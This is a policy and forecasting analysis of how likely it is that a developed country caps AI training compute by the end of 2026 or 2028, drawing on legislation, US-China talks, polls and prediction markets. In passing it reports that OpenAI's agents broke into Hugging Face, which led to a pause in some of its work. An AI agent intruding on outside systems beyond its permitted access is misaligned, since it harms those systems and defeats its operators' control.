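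A determined government might also hide a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the speeds in the table, 10,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit in three days.

### What could one country do alone?

| Method | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | The government can order sellers to provide them | It needs help from foreign sellers or their governments |
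| Register of clusters | It can make registration compulsory | It has to trust another government's register or check it |
| Satellites | They work, though inspectors rarely need them | They work without permission, for sites of about 10,000 H100s or more |
| Electricity records | It can order utilities to provide them | It needs the other country's cooperation |
| Site inspections | It can give inspectors a legal right to enter | The host has to agree |
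| Informers | It can protect and reward them | It can offer them asylum |
| Penalties | It can fine or prosecute offenders | It can mostly use sanctions and export controls |

A national cap could depend almost entirely on the middle column, parts of which could start quickly. Scher and colleagues expect that authorities could register all clusters of at least 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of at least 1,000 within ten days, if they had prepared. That would cover most of the chips, because they are concentrated in relatively few places. Police could later look for smaller clusters by posing as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips, and the government could offer to buy chips from owners who came forward.

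Most countries would need other governments' help to track new chips from the factory, because hardly any make their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, only three companies make the special memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of one essential machine. With so few suppliers, new chips are easy to monitor if those companies' governments cooperate. Without that help, a country could still register chips at its border, but it would miss smuggled ones.

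Training spread over several sites is harder to detect, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and harder still if the sites are in different countries. A company could also do the whole run abroad. The country with the cap could forbid its companies from training above the limit anywhere, but its inspectors would have no right to enter a data centre in Norway, for example, and the electricity records and most of the witnesses would be there too.

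## Who supports a national cap, who opposes it, and why?

No government of a developed country appears to support a cap on training compute. In the United States, Sanders, Casar, Ansari and some employees of AI companies are the main supporters of anything close to one. President Trump opposes rules that would slow AI down. Many company leaders and employees also want a slower pace, but they mostly ask for coordination between companies and countries, which a national cap wouldn't provide.

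### The American supporters

Sanders and Casar want to pause advanced AI because they think its developers are losing control of it. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his Senate office, Sanders says company leaders admit they don't fully understand their technology, and argues that it would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. Casar complains that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Neither argues for limiting compute in particular, and their reasons would support a different measure equally well.

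Some people who build these systems back the bill. The Associated Press quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

In late November Ansari reposted an essay on superintelligence by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and wrote that action "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Wang had warned against a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to leave the "default path", a much weaker request than a pause.

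Others who share the sponsors' worries want milder measures. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary", Roll Call reported. He had already called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Lau and colleagues describe a roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that would let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models after they have been trained.

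### Trump, his executive order and the accord

Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is winning and must keep winning. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" ("super intelligence", his preferred name for AI). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) also quotes his remark that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management.

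His main written policy on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on classified tests of their hacking abilities, not on their training compute.

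That part of the order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model, but it does not ban one either. The Washington Times (2026) overstated the clause when it reported that the order "explicitly prohibits" such a requirement. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could replace the order.

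Even this mild order was hard to agree on. Trump postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy in May because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Some people involved wanted compulsory testing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, got them to accept a voluntary scheme and a shorter testing period, a source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The Washington Times reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the order and that OpenAI supported it.

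Trump's officials have still intervened against individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found its capabilities were similar to those of the Anthropic models. So the administration will restrict a finished model that worries it, but a general limit on training would be a much bigger change.

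On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is a voluntary pledge that no court could enforce, so it fails step 1 of the six-step test.

### Companies and employees who want a slower pace

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked in July about the "need" to slow down. According to the news agency ANI, Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*,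 proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and cooperating globally. None of the three called for a national cap in these statements.

The 1,224 signatories of the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", all from frontier AI companies, want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, explains that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. A compute cap could be one of the tools, but the signatories didn't endorse one by signing the letter.

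The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in a 2019 report that restricting AI on a "better safe than sorry" principle would hurt growth and American competitiveness. The report predates the incidents of 2026, but its argument would apply more strongly to a cap than to the milder rules ITIF had in mind. Other critics think talk of an apocalypse is advertising for the AI industry and distracts from the harm AI does to ordinary people, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

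### Other rich governments

The governments of the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea have all acknowledged that advanced AI could be dangerous, but they also want more of it at home:

- The **European Commission** announced a €20 billion fund in 2025 for "gigafactories", sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each.
- The **British** government plans to increase the state's own AI computing power twentyfold by 2030.
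- **Japan** wants to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.
- **South Korea** wants to be one of the top three AI powers. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply its government and companies with more than 260,000 chips.

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks acceptable. That promise could stop a training run, but it includes no compute figure, and each company decides for itself what counts as acceptable.

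### What the United States and China have agreed

In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The most concrete result was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described this understanding the next day in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included it. China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

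All of this concerns how people use AI and what governments do after an accident. Before the meeting, Bessent had also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

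Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the incident channel could work, both governments would need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. A shared compute limit would need far more groundwork. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but nothing in the talks so far points to a limit on training.

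### The arguments about a cap in one country

#### Competition between developers

The best argument for a legal cap is that developers may be unable to stop without one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. In this invented version, two companies each decide whether to pause. Higher numbers are better, and company A's result comes first.

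| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and nothing by pausing. So A continues whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. A law that took more than 2 points from any company that continued would make pausing the better choice for both.

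A national cap can stop a race between two companies only if it covers both. A US cap would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, so it would stop most of the race between the largest developers. But if an American company's rival is Chinese, a US law forces the American company to pause while its rival continues, which is the worst result for the American company.

The numbers might also be wrong. A company that thought the next model had a real chance of killing everyone, including its own staff, should pause even if its rivals don't. OpenAI paused some of its work on its own this summer, so competition doesn't rule out every voluntary pause. But a company under pressure from investors is more likely to pause for a few weeks than for a year.

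#### Training abroad

If a German developer avoided a national cap by training in Norway, Germany would lose some business and the world would be no safer.

The United States would have less trouble with companies moving training abroad, because it already hosts most of the largest known runs and a replacement site would take time to build. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, which few places have to spare. The US government could also refuse to export chips for forbidden runs, as the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act want. A company might still move its headquarters as well as its training, but the chips would remain subject to American export rules. The objection that training would move abroad is strong against a German cap and only moderately strong against an American one.

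#### China

Bessent argues that American companies must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The objection to a pause depends on the size of that lead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If the gap is still that size and Chinese developers kept up their pace, a one-year American pause would put China ahead.

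Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat, because they learn from American models and research. They also have fewer good chips, and Bessent himself thinks China's chips are "probably many years behind". But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which gives it a reason to keep going while the United States stands still.

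Supporters and opponents also disagree about what the danger is. If it's a hostile government with better AI, giving up America's lead is a serious drawback. If the danger is that nobody can control the next generation of models, the lead matters much less, because the winner would lose control too. But in that case an American cap helps only if it slows AI development worldwide, for instance because China adopts a cap too.

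Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would take cooperation with China, and he told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had managed to reach a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. His example supports a joint limit better than a national one, because their 1987 treaty required both countries to destroy missiles. Casar argues that waiting for a treaty would mean relying on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk, and that no other industry works that way.

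#### Useful research

A cap of 10^25 FLOP would not affect most specialised scientific models. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to its developer. That is about a ninth of the cap, but slightly above MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

General-purpose models are the harder case, because scientists now use them too and the best ones are far above 10^25. During a pause, researchers could keep using existing models, but better ones would arrive later, as would any treatments discovered with their help. Casar says he is excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", but a year's delay would harm people who are ill now, and supporters have to argue that avoiding the danger justifies that harm.

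#### Firms already ahead

A cap on new training would protect companies that trained large models before the cap took effect. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, xAI could keep selling Grok 4, but a new company could not legally train a rival using the same amount of compute.

However, a cap would also stop the leaders from pulling further ahead, and smaller companies could catch up as methods improved. Hundreds of companies could afford to train up to the limit, since renting the chips would cost only a few million dollars. Under a licensing rule, they would also need lawyers and safety teams, which large companies can afford more easily. If lawmakers worried that a cap would protect the leaders, they could make companies withdraw older models trained above the limit, though customers would hate it.

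#### A sudden jump afterwards

Opponents also worry about what happens when a temporary cap ends, because chips and ideas could pile up in the meantime. Suppose the cap lasts two years, the compute available for a single run grows fourfold a year, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold:

4² × 3² = 16 × 9 = 144

On the day the cap ended, a developer could start a training run effectively 144 times larger than the last big one. Without the cap, the industry would have reached the same point in smaller steps, and each new model would have given researchers a chance to notice problems.

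Both growth rates would probably fall during the cap. Developers would buy fewer chips for training, though they would still want chips to run finished models. They also couldn't test new methods at full scale. The government could also raise the limit gradually. If the limit started at 10^25 FLOP and quadrupled every six months, companies couldn't exceed 10^27 FLOP for two years. This seems a good answer to the objection, provided officials keep to the timetable for raising the limit when companies with idle chips ask them to raise it faster.

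### Why hasn't a small country adopted one?

A symbolic cap would have almost no direct cost in a country without frontier developers, and small countries sometimes ban things they don't have. New Zealand, for example, had never owned nuclear weapons when it outlawed them in 1987.

New Zealand's ban on nuclear-armed ships led the United States to suspend its security guarantee. A compute cap would bother Washington less, but Trump has said he "won't allow" rules that stifle AI, and few small countries want a quarrel with him over a law that changes nothing at home. They may also hope to attract data centres. Iceland, for example, has cheap electricity and a cool climate, but a ban on the largest training runs would put off some of the richest customers.

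A symbolic cap would also bring little benefit. It wouldn't make the country safer, because a dangerous model trained abroad could harm its people just as easily. Its main use would be as an example to other countries, but a government can set an example with much less work by signing a declaration. A cap would require ministers to define training compute, choose a regulator and defend the limit in parliament. A country could still adopt one if a single determined minister took up the idea, but there is no sign of such a minister yet.

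### What do voters want?

Polls show wide support for regulating AI and somewhat less for pausing it. No well-known poll appears to include a question about limiting training compute.

In 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The first option didn't specify any rule, so it was easy to agree with.

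In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults about pausing some kinds of AI research. It estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause and 25% would oppose one. YouGov polls that year found around 60% support, and Rethink Priorities thought its own more neutral wording might explain the difference.

In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. In a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults in January 2025, 60% favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, and 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Campaign groups that want such restrictions paid for both surveys, so the choice of questions deserves some suspicion.

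People who support a pause would probably accept a compute cap as a way to carry it out. But most people have never heard of a FLOP, and their answers to a poll could change a lot if the question mentioned China or the drawbacks of delay.

The polls from this autumn are more recent but less relevant. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll in November that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. Those voters include both people who fear superintelligence and people who are angry about their electricity bills. A survey by the Associated Press, its polling partner NORC and the University of Chicago found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Those worries are more likely to win votes for limits on data centres than for a cap on training.

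## How likely is a cap by the deadline?

The chance that a developed country will have a compute cap in force on 31 December 2026 is about 0.1%. It is about 0.2% on the lenient reading, which also counts a law that has passed but not yet taken effect. Some forecasters gave much higher figures, mostly in small play-money markets. The chance for the end of 2028 is perhaps 5%, because two more years would give a government time to react to a disaster or reach a deal with other countries.

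### What did forecasters expect?

Manifold traders put the chance of a limit in any developed country at 21% in 2025, apparently as early as April, and at 17% in mid-December. Both prices predate this summer's hacking incidents and the Sanders and Casar bill. The table compares the December price with forecasts on related questions.

| Question | Site | Chance | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
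| Any developed country limits training compute by 2026 | Manifold | 17% | December 2025 | Not shown |
| US limits how much computing capacity people or companies may have before 2026 | Manifold | 1.5% | December 2025 | 15 |
| The same US question | Metaculus | 0.1% | December 2024 | 80 |
| Any country bans advanced AI before 2027 | Manifold | 20% | May 2026 | 5 |
| US limits computing capacity before 2050 | Metaculus | 39.9% | June 2026 | 106 |
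| US and China agree to limit frontier AI before 2029 | Metaculus | 9% | June 2026 | 144 |

The second and third rows are the best evidence that small markets set the probability of unlikely events too high. Both sites asked the same question, which Metaculus resolved as No. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Yes at 0.1% with a year to go. Manifold traders still put it at 1.5%, fifteen times higher, with only two weeks left for it to happen.

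The Metaculus forecast for 2050 has barely moved in two years. In an older copy of the question, haukurth's *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?*, 100 forecasters put the chance at 42%. So forecasters seem to think that limits on computing are quite likely eventually, but not soon.

Real-money prediction markets don't help much, because no well-known one covers a training cap. The closest, Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, stood at 32% in March 2026. A US law that limited how developers train language models would resolve it to yes, but so would one that only banned chatbots from some uses.

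#### Why a small market can stay too high

Manifold's pricing formula makes it cheap to raise the price of a long shot and expensive to lower it again. In a simplified version, the site holds a pool of Yes shares and No shares. Each share pays Ṁ1 if it turns out right (Ṁ stands for mana, the site's play money). If the pool holds y Yes shares and n No shares, then:

price of Yes = n ÷ (y + n), and every trade must leave y × n unchanged

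Suppose the pool began with 100 shares of each kind and the price has since fallen to 2%. The pool now holds 700 Yes shares and about 14 No shares.

1. An enthusiast spends Ṁ36 on Yes. The pool changes to 200 Yes and 50 No, and the price jumps to 20%.
2. A sceptic who wants to push the price back to 2% has to spend Ṁ500 on No. If the answer is No, the sceptic's profit is Ṁ36.

New users start with Ṁ1,000, so the sceptic would tie up half of that to earn 7%, possibly after waiting a year or more. Most people can find a better use for their mana. This is less of a problem in a market with many traders, because someone will usually trade for even a small profit.

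Vague wording can also raise the price. A trader might think a real cap has almost no chance but still buy Yes at 5%, in case the market's creator counts the EU's threshold as a "limit". That is a sensible bet on the creator's ruling, but it is weak evidence of what governments will do.

Manifold says its forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average. That accuracy would be impressive for an election, but an error of 4 points matters more when an event is very unlikely. If the true chance of a cap is 0.1%, a forecast of 4% is within 4 points but forty times too high.

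### What does the record since 2023 suggest?

Another starting point is how long governments have had to act. The March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training also asked governments to impose one if companies refused. In the about 44 months since then, no developed country appears to have adopted a cap.

Laplace's rule of succession turns a record like this into a probability. If something has happened s times in n tries, the rule puts the chance that it happens on the next try at:

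(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Without the additions, the rule would give a zero chance to anything that hasn't happened yet. They have the same effect as adding two imaginary tries, one of which succeeded. With no caps in 44 months, the chance for the next month is 1 ÷ 46, or about 2%.

This is too high, mainly because the rule starts by treating every monthly probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. That implies a 50% chance of a cap in the first month, which nobody believed in 2023. The same assumption gives a 36% chance of a cap within the next 25 months. The starting date is also arbitrary. Counting from 1956, when researchers first met under the name "artificial intelligence", would give about 0.1% for the next month.

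The rule also leaves out public evidence about the coming month. Before a law passes, a government usually announces a plan, a committee holds hearings, and newspapers report that a vote is close. None of this appears to be happening with a cap in any developed country.

The record may understate the chance of a surprise cap. Governments had little reason to act in 2023, but this year's hacking incidents may have raised the monthly chance above the 44-month average. Even so, a government that changed its mind today would have only four weeks to enact a cap before the deadline.

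### Is there time to pass a law?

#### The United States

The House's last scheduled day is 17 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026), so it has at most ten weekdays from 4 December. The Senate plans to finish on 18 December, though the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that this could slip towards Christmas.

Congress must also fund the government by 11 December to avoid a shutdown. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) quotes Politico's list of other priorities, which covers the defence bill, a farm bill, nominations, building permits, college athletics and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress, but not a limit on AI training.

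The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have to leave committee, pass both Republican-led chambers and win 60 votes in the Senate. The Los Angeles Times noted in September that this Congress had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. Supporters could add the pause to the defence bill, but leaders of both parties would have to risk a bill that was already in trouble. A Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed in July, according to The Rio Times' *What a Lame-Duck Congress Can Still Pass* (2026).

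Even a bill that Congress passed on 18 December might not become law in time. The president has ten days to sign or veto a bill, not counting Sundays, so he could wait until 30 December. If Congress had already adjourned for good, an unsigned bill would not become law.

#### The EU, South Korea and everyone else

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, according to the background to Manifold's *Will any country officially ban or heavily restrict*. The EU took only about eight months to propose and pass the Digital Omnibus, but that law mostly gave companies more time. A law that banned their largest training runs would meet much more resistance.

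South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and the Act took effect almost thirteen months later. If South Korea passed a cap this month and it took effect after the same delay, developers would have to comply from early 2028. The cap would count under the lenient reading but not the strict one.

Most other parliaments will soon stop for Christmas, and Australia's usually finishes its year in late November or early December. They can be recalled in an emergency, but a symbolic cap on training would hardly justify a recall.

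### Could an emergency order do it?

A regulator can act very quickly if it already has the power. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and an age check. EU privacy law already let the authority issue such an order, so Italy didn't need to pass a new law.

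That order concerned one company's use of data, so it wasn't a cap. No regulator in a developed country appears to have a similar power over the size of training runs. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model from sale comes closest.

A government without the power to impose a cap needs a new law, and some parliaments have passed laws very quickly after a shock. A gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019. Six days later the government restricted sales of most semi-automatic weapons by order, and a law banning them took effect on 12 April, 28 days after the attack. At that speed, a law prompted by a disaster on 3 December would take effect on 31 December. But New Zealand had an obvious target for the ban and a long-standing gun law to amend. After an AI disaster, ministers might not know for weeks which model was responsible or how much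 compute was used to train it.

The EU has an emergency procedure too. In autumn 2022 it adopted limits on energy companies' revenues in about three weeks, because national governments can pass some crisis measures without the European Parliament. The treaty article they used covers severe economic difficulties, especially shortages, so a cap on AI training would be an awkward fit.

In the United States, Trump could try to stretch an existing law, such as the Korean War-era Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his 2023 reporting rule. Trump opposes limits on AI, but after a catastrophe he might order every company to stop training. A simple order to stop would restrain developers more than a cap would, but traders could still argue about whether it set a limit on compute.

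### The estimate for 31 December 2026

The emergency route needs three things to happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI disaster in the next four weeks shocking enough to make a ban on training a serious option. If it happens, suppose there is a 5% chance that some developed country bans large training runs before the end of the month and, if one does, a 40% chance that the ban qualifies under the strict reading.

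1% × 5% × 40% = 0.02%

On the lenient reading, the last figure might be 80%, which gives a probability of 0.04%. These inputs are guesses, but doubling any one of them would add only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

| Route | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Emergency order or law after a disaster | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| A cap that already exists and has escaped notice | 0.05% | 0.10% |
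| **Total** | **0.08%, or about 0.1%** | **0.17%, or about 0.2%** |

The largest entry is for a cap that has gone unnoticed. With dozens of developed countries, a small one could have put a compute limit in a regulation that got no attention abroad. This is unlikely, because campaigners and AI companies would both have good reasons to publicise such a rule.

For a bettor, the chance of a Yes is somewhat higher, because the market's creator could resolve the question as Yes over something that isn't a cap. That risk is perhaps 1%, several times the chance of a real cap. It probably isn't much higher, because the market was still open in December 2025, four months after the EU's duties for models above 10^25 FLOP began. A creator who considered those duties a cap could already have resolved it.

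### Could the next Congress pass one?

The Congress that meets on 3 January 2027 will be friendlier to AI regulation, but Democrats can't pass a cap alone. They hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three undecided, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. The table assumes everyone votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
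|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

House Democrats could lose 41 of their own votes and still pass a bill. Passing it in the Senate would be harder. Democrats there could abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, but the president could still veto the bill.

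Trump seems ready to use his veto. Reuters' *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* reported that he said the day after the election that he would probably get along with Democrats "unless they want to be destructive, but I have the power of the veto". The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reported that he had earlier threatened to veto everything they passed, but said on 20 November that he might work with them on healthcare. His term runs until 20 January 2029, so while he stays in office, any US law passed by the end of 2028 needs his consent or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

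The assumption that all Democrats would vote for a cap is also generous. Crowell & Moring list more than a dozen AI proposals for the new Congress, most of which concern testing, incident reports, liability or data centres. A few go further. Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban recursive self-improvement and superintelligence. As described, neither plan would cap compute.

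On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change the federal permit process and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The vote suggests that many senators from both parties are willing to regulate how the AI industry builds, but the Senate has held no comparable vote on how large AI models may be.

### The estimate for the end of 2028

On the strict reading, a reasonable estimate of the probability of a cap by 31 December 2028 is 5%, with a range of 2% to 10%. On the lenient reading, it is about 7%, with a range of 3% to 15%. The strict estimate adds roughly 2% for the United States, 1% for the EU and its members, and a little under 2% for all other developed countries together.

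The chance of a US cap depends mostly on Trump, and a deal with China is probably the most likely way he would sign one. In June, before the September summit, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a US-China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 at 9%. Such an agreement could restrict something other than compute, and it would still need legal force in the US, so only a fraction of that 9% counts toward a legal compute cap.

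Their forecasts for a weaker agreement aren't much higher. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 19% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030. They would probably have given a higher chance if they thought the two governments were close to setting a real limit.

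Negotiations might also take too long. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on a 2023 forecast by the researcher Oliver Guest that an agreement would come about four years after leaders in both countries grasped the danger. If they grasped it this September, the agreement would come around 2030. The post's first guess was one or two years, which would just meet the deadline.

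Outside the United States, a determined government could pass a cap in two years. The EU could do it if the Commission made a proposal by early 2027 and the member states hurried. Each of the other countries is very unlikely to act, but there are about ten of them, and each would need only a simple majority in its own parliament.

Several events would change the estimate. The figures below are rough judgements about the strict reading.

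| Event | New estimate for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Trump publicly supports a limit on training | 30% |
| The European Commission proposes a cap during 2027 | 20% |
| Investigators trace a disaster with many deaths to a frontier model | 15% to 20% |
| The House passes the pause, but with fewer than 290 votes | 7% |
| Congress passes the FRONTIER Act without a cap | 4% |
| 2027 passes without a serious AI incident | 2% to 3% |

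A House vote for the pause should raise the estimate only slightly, because the Senate would still have to pass it and the president could veto it. The FRONTIER Act could affect the odds in both directions. It would let politicians say that they had dealt with the most dangerous models, which would weaken the demand for a cap. But according to Crowell & Moring, it would also let the commerce secretary issue an "emergency order" suspending a company's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That would give the United States a quick legal way to stop a training run, although each order would apply to a particular developer and the secretary would first have to find that the model posed such a risk.
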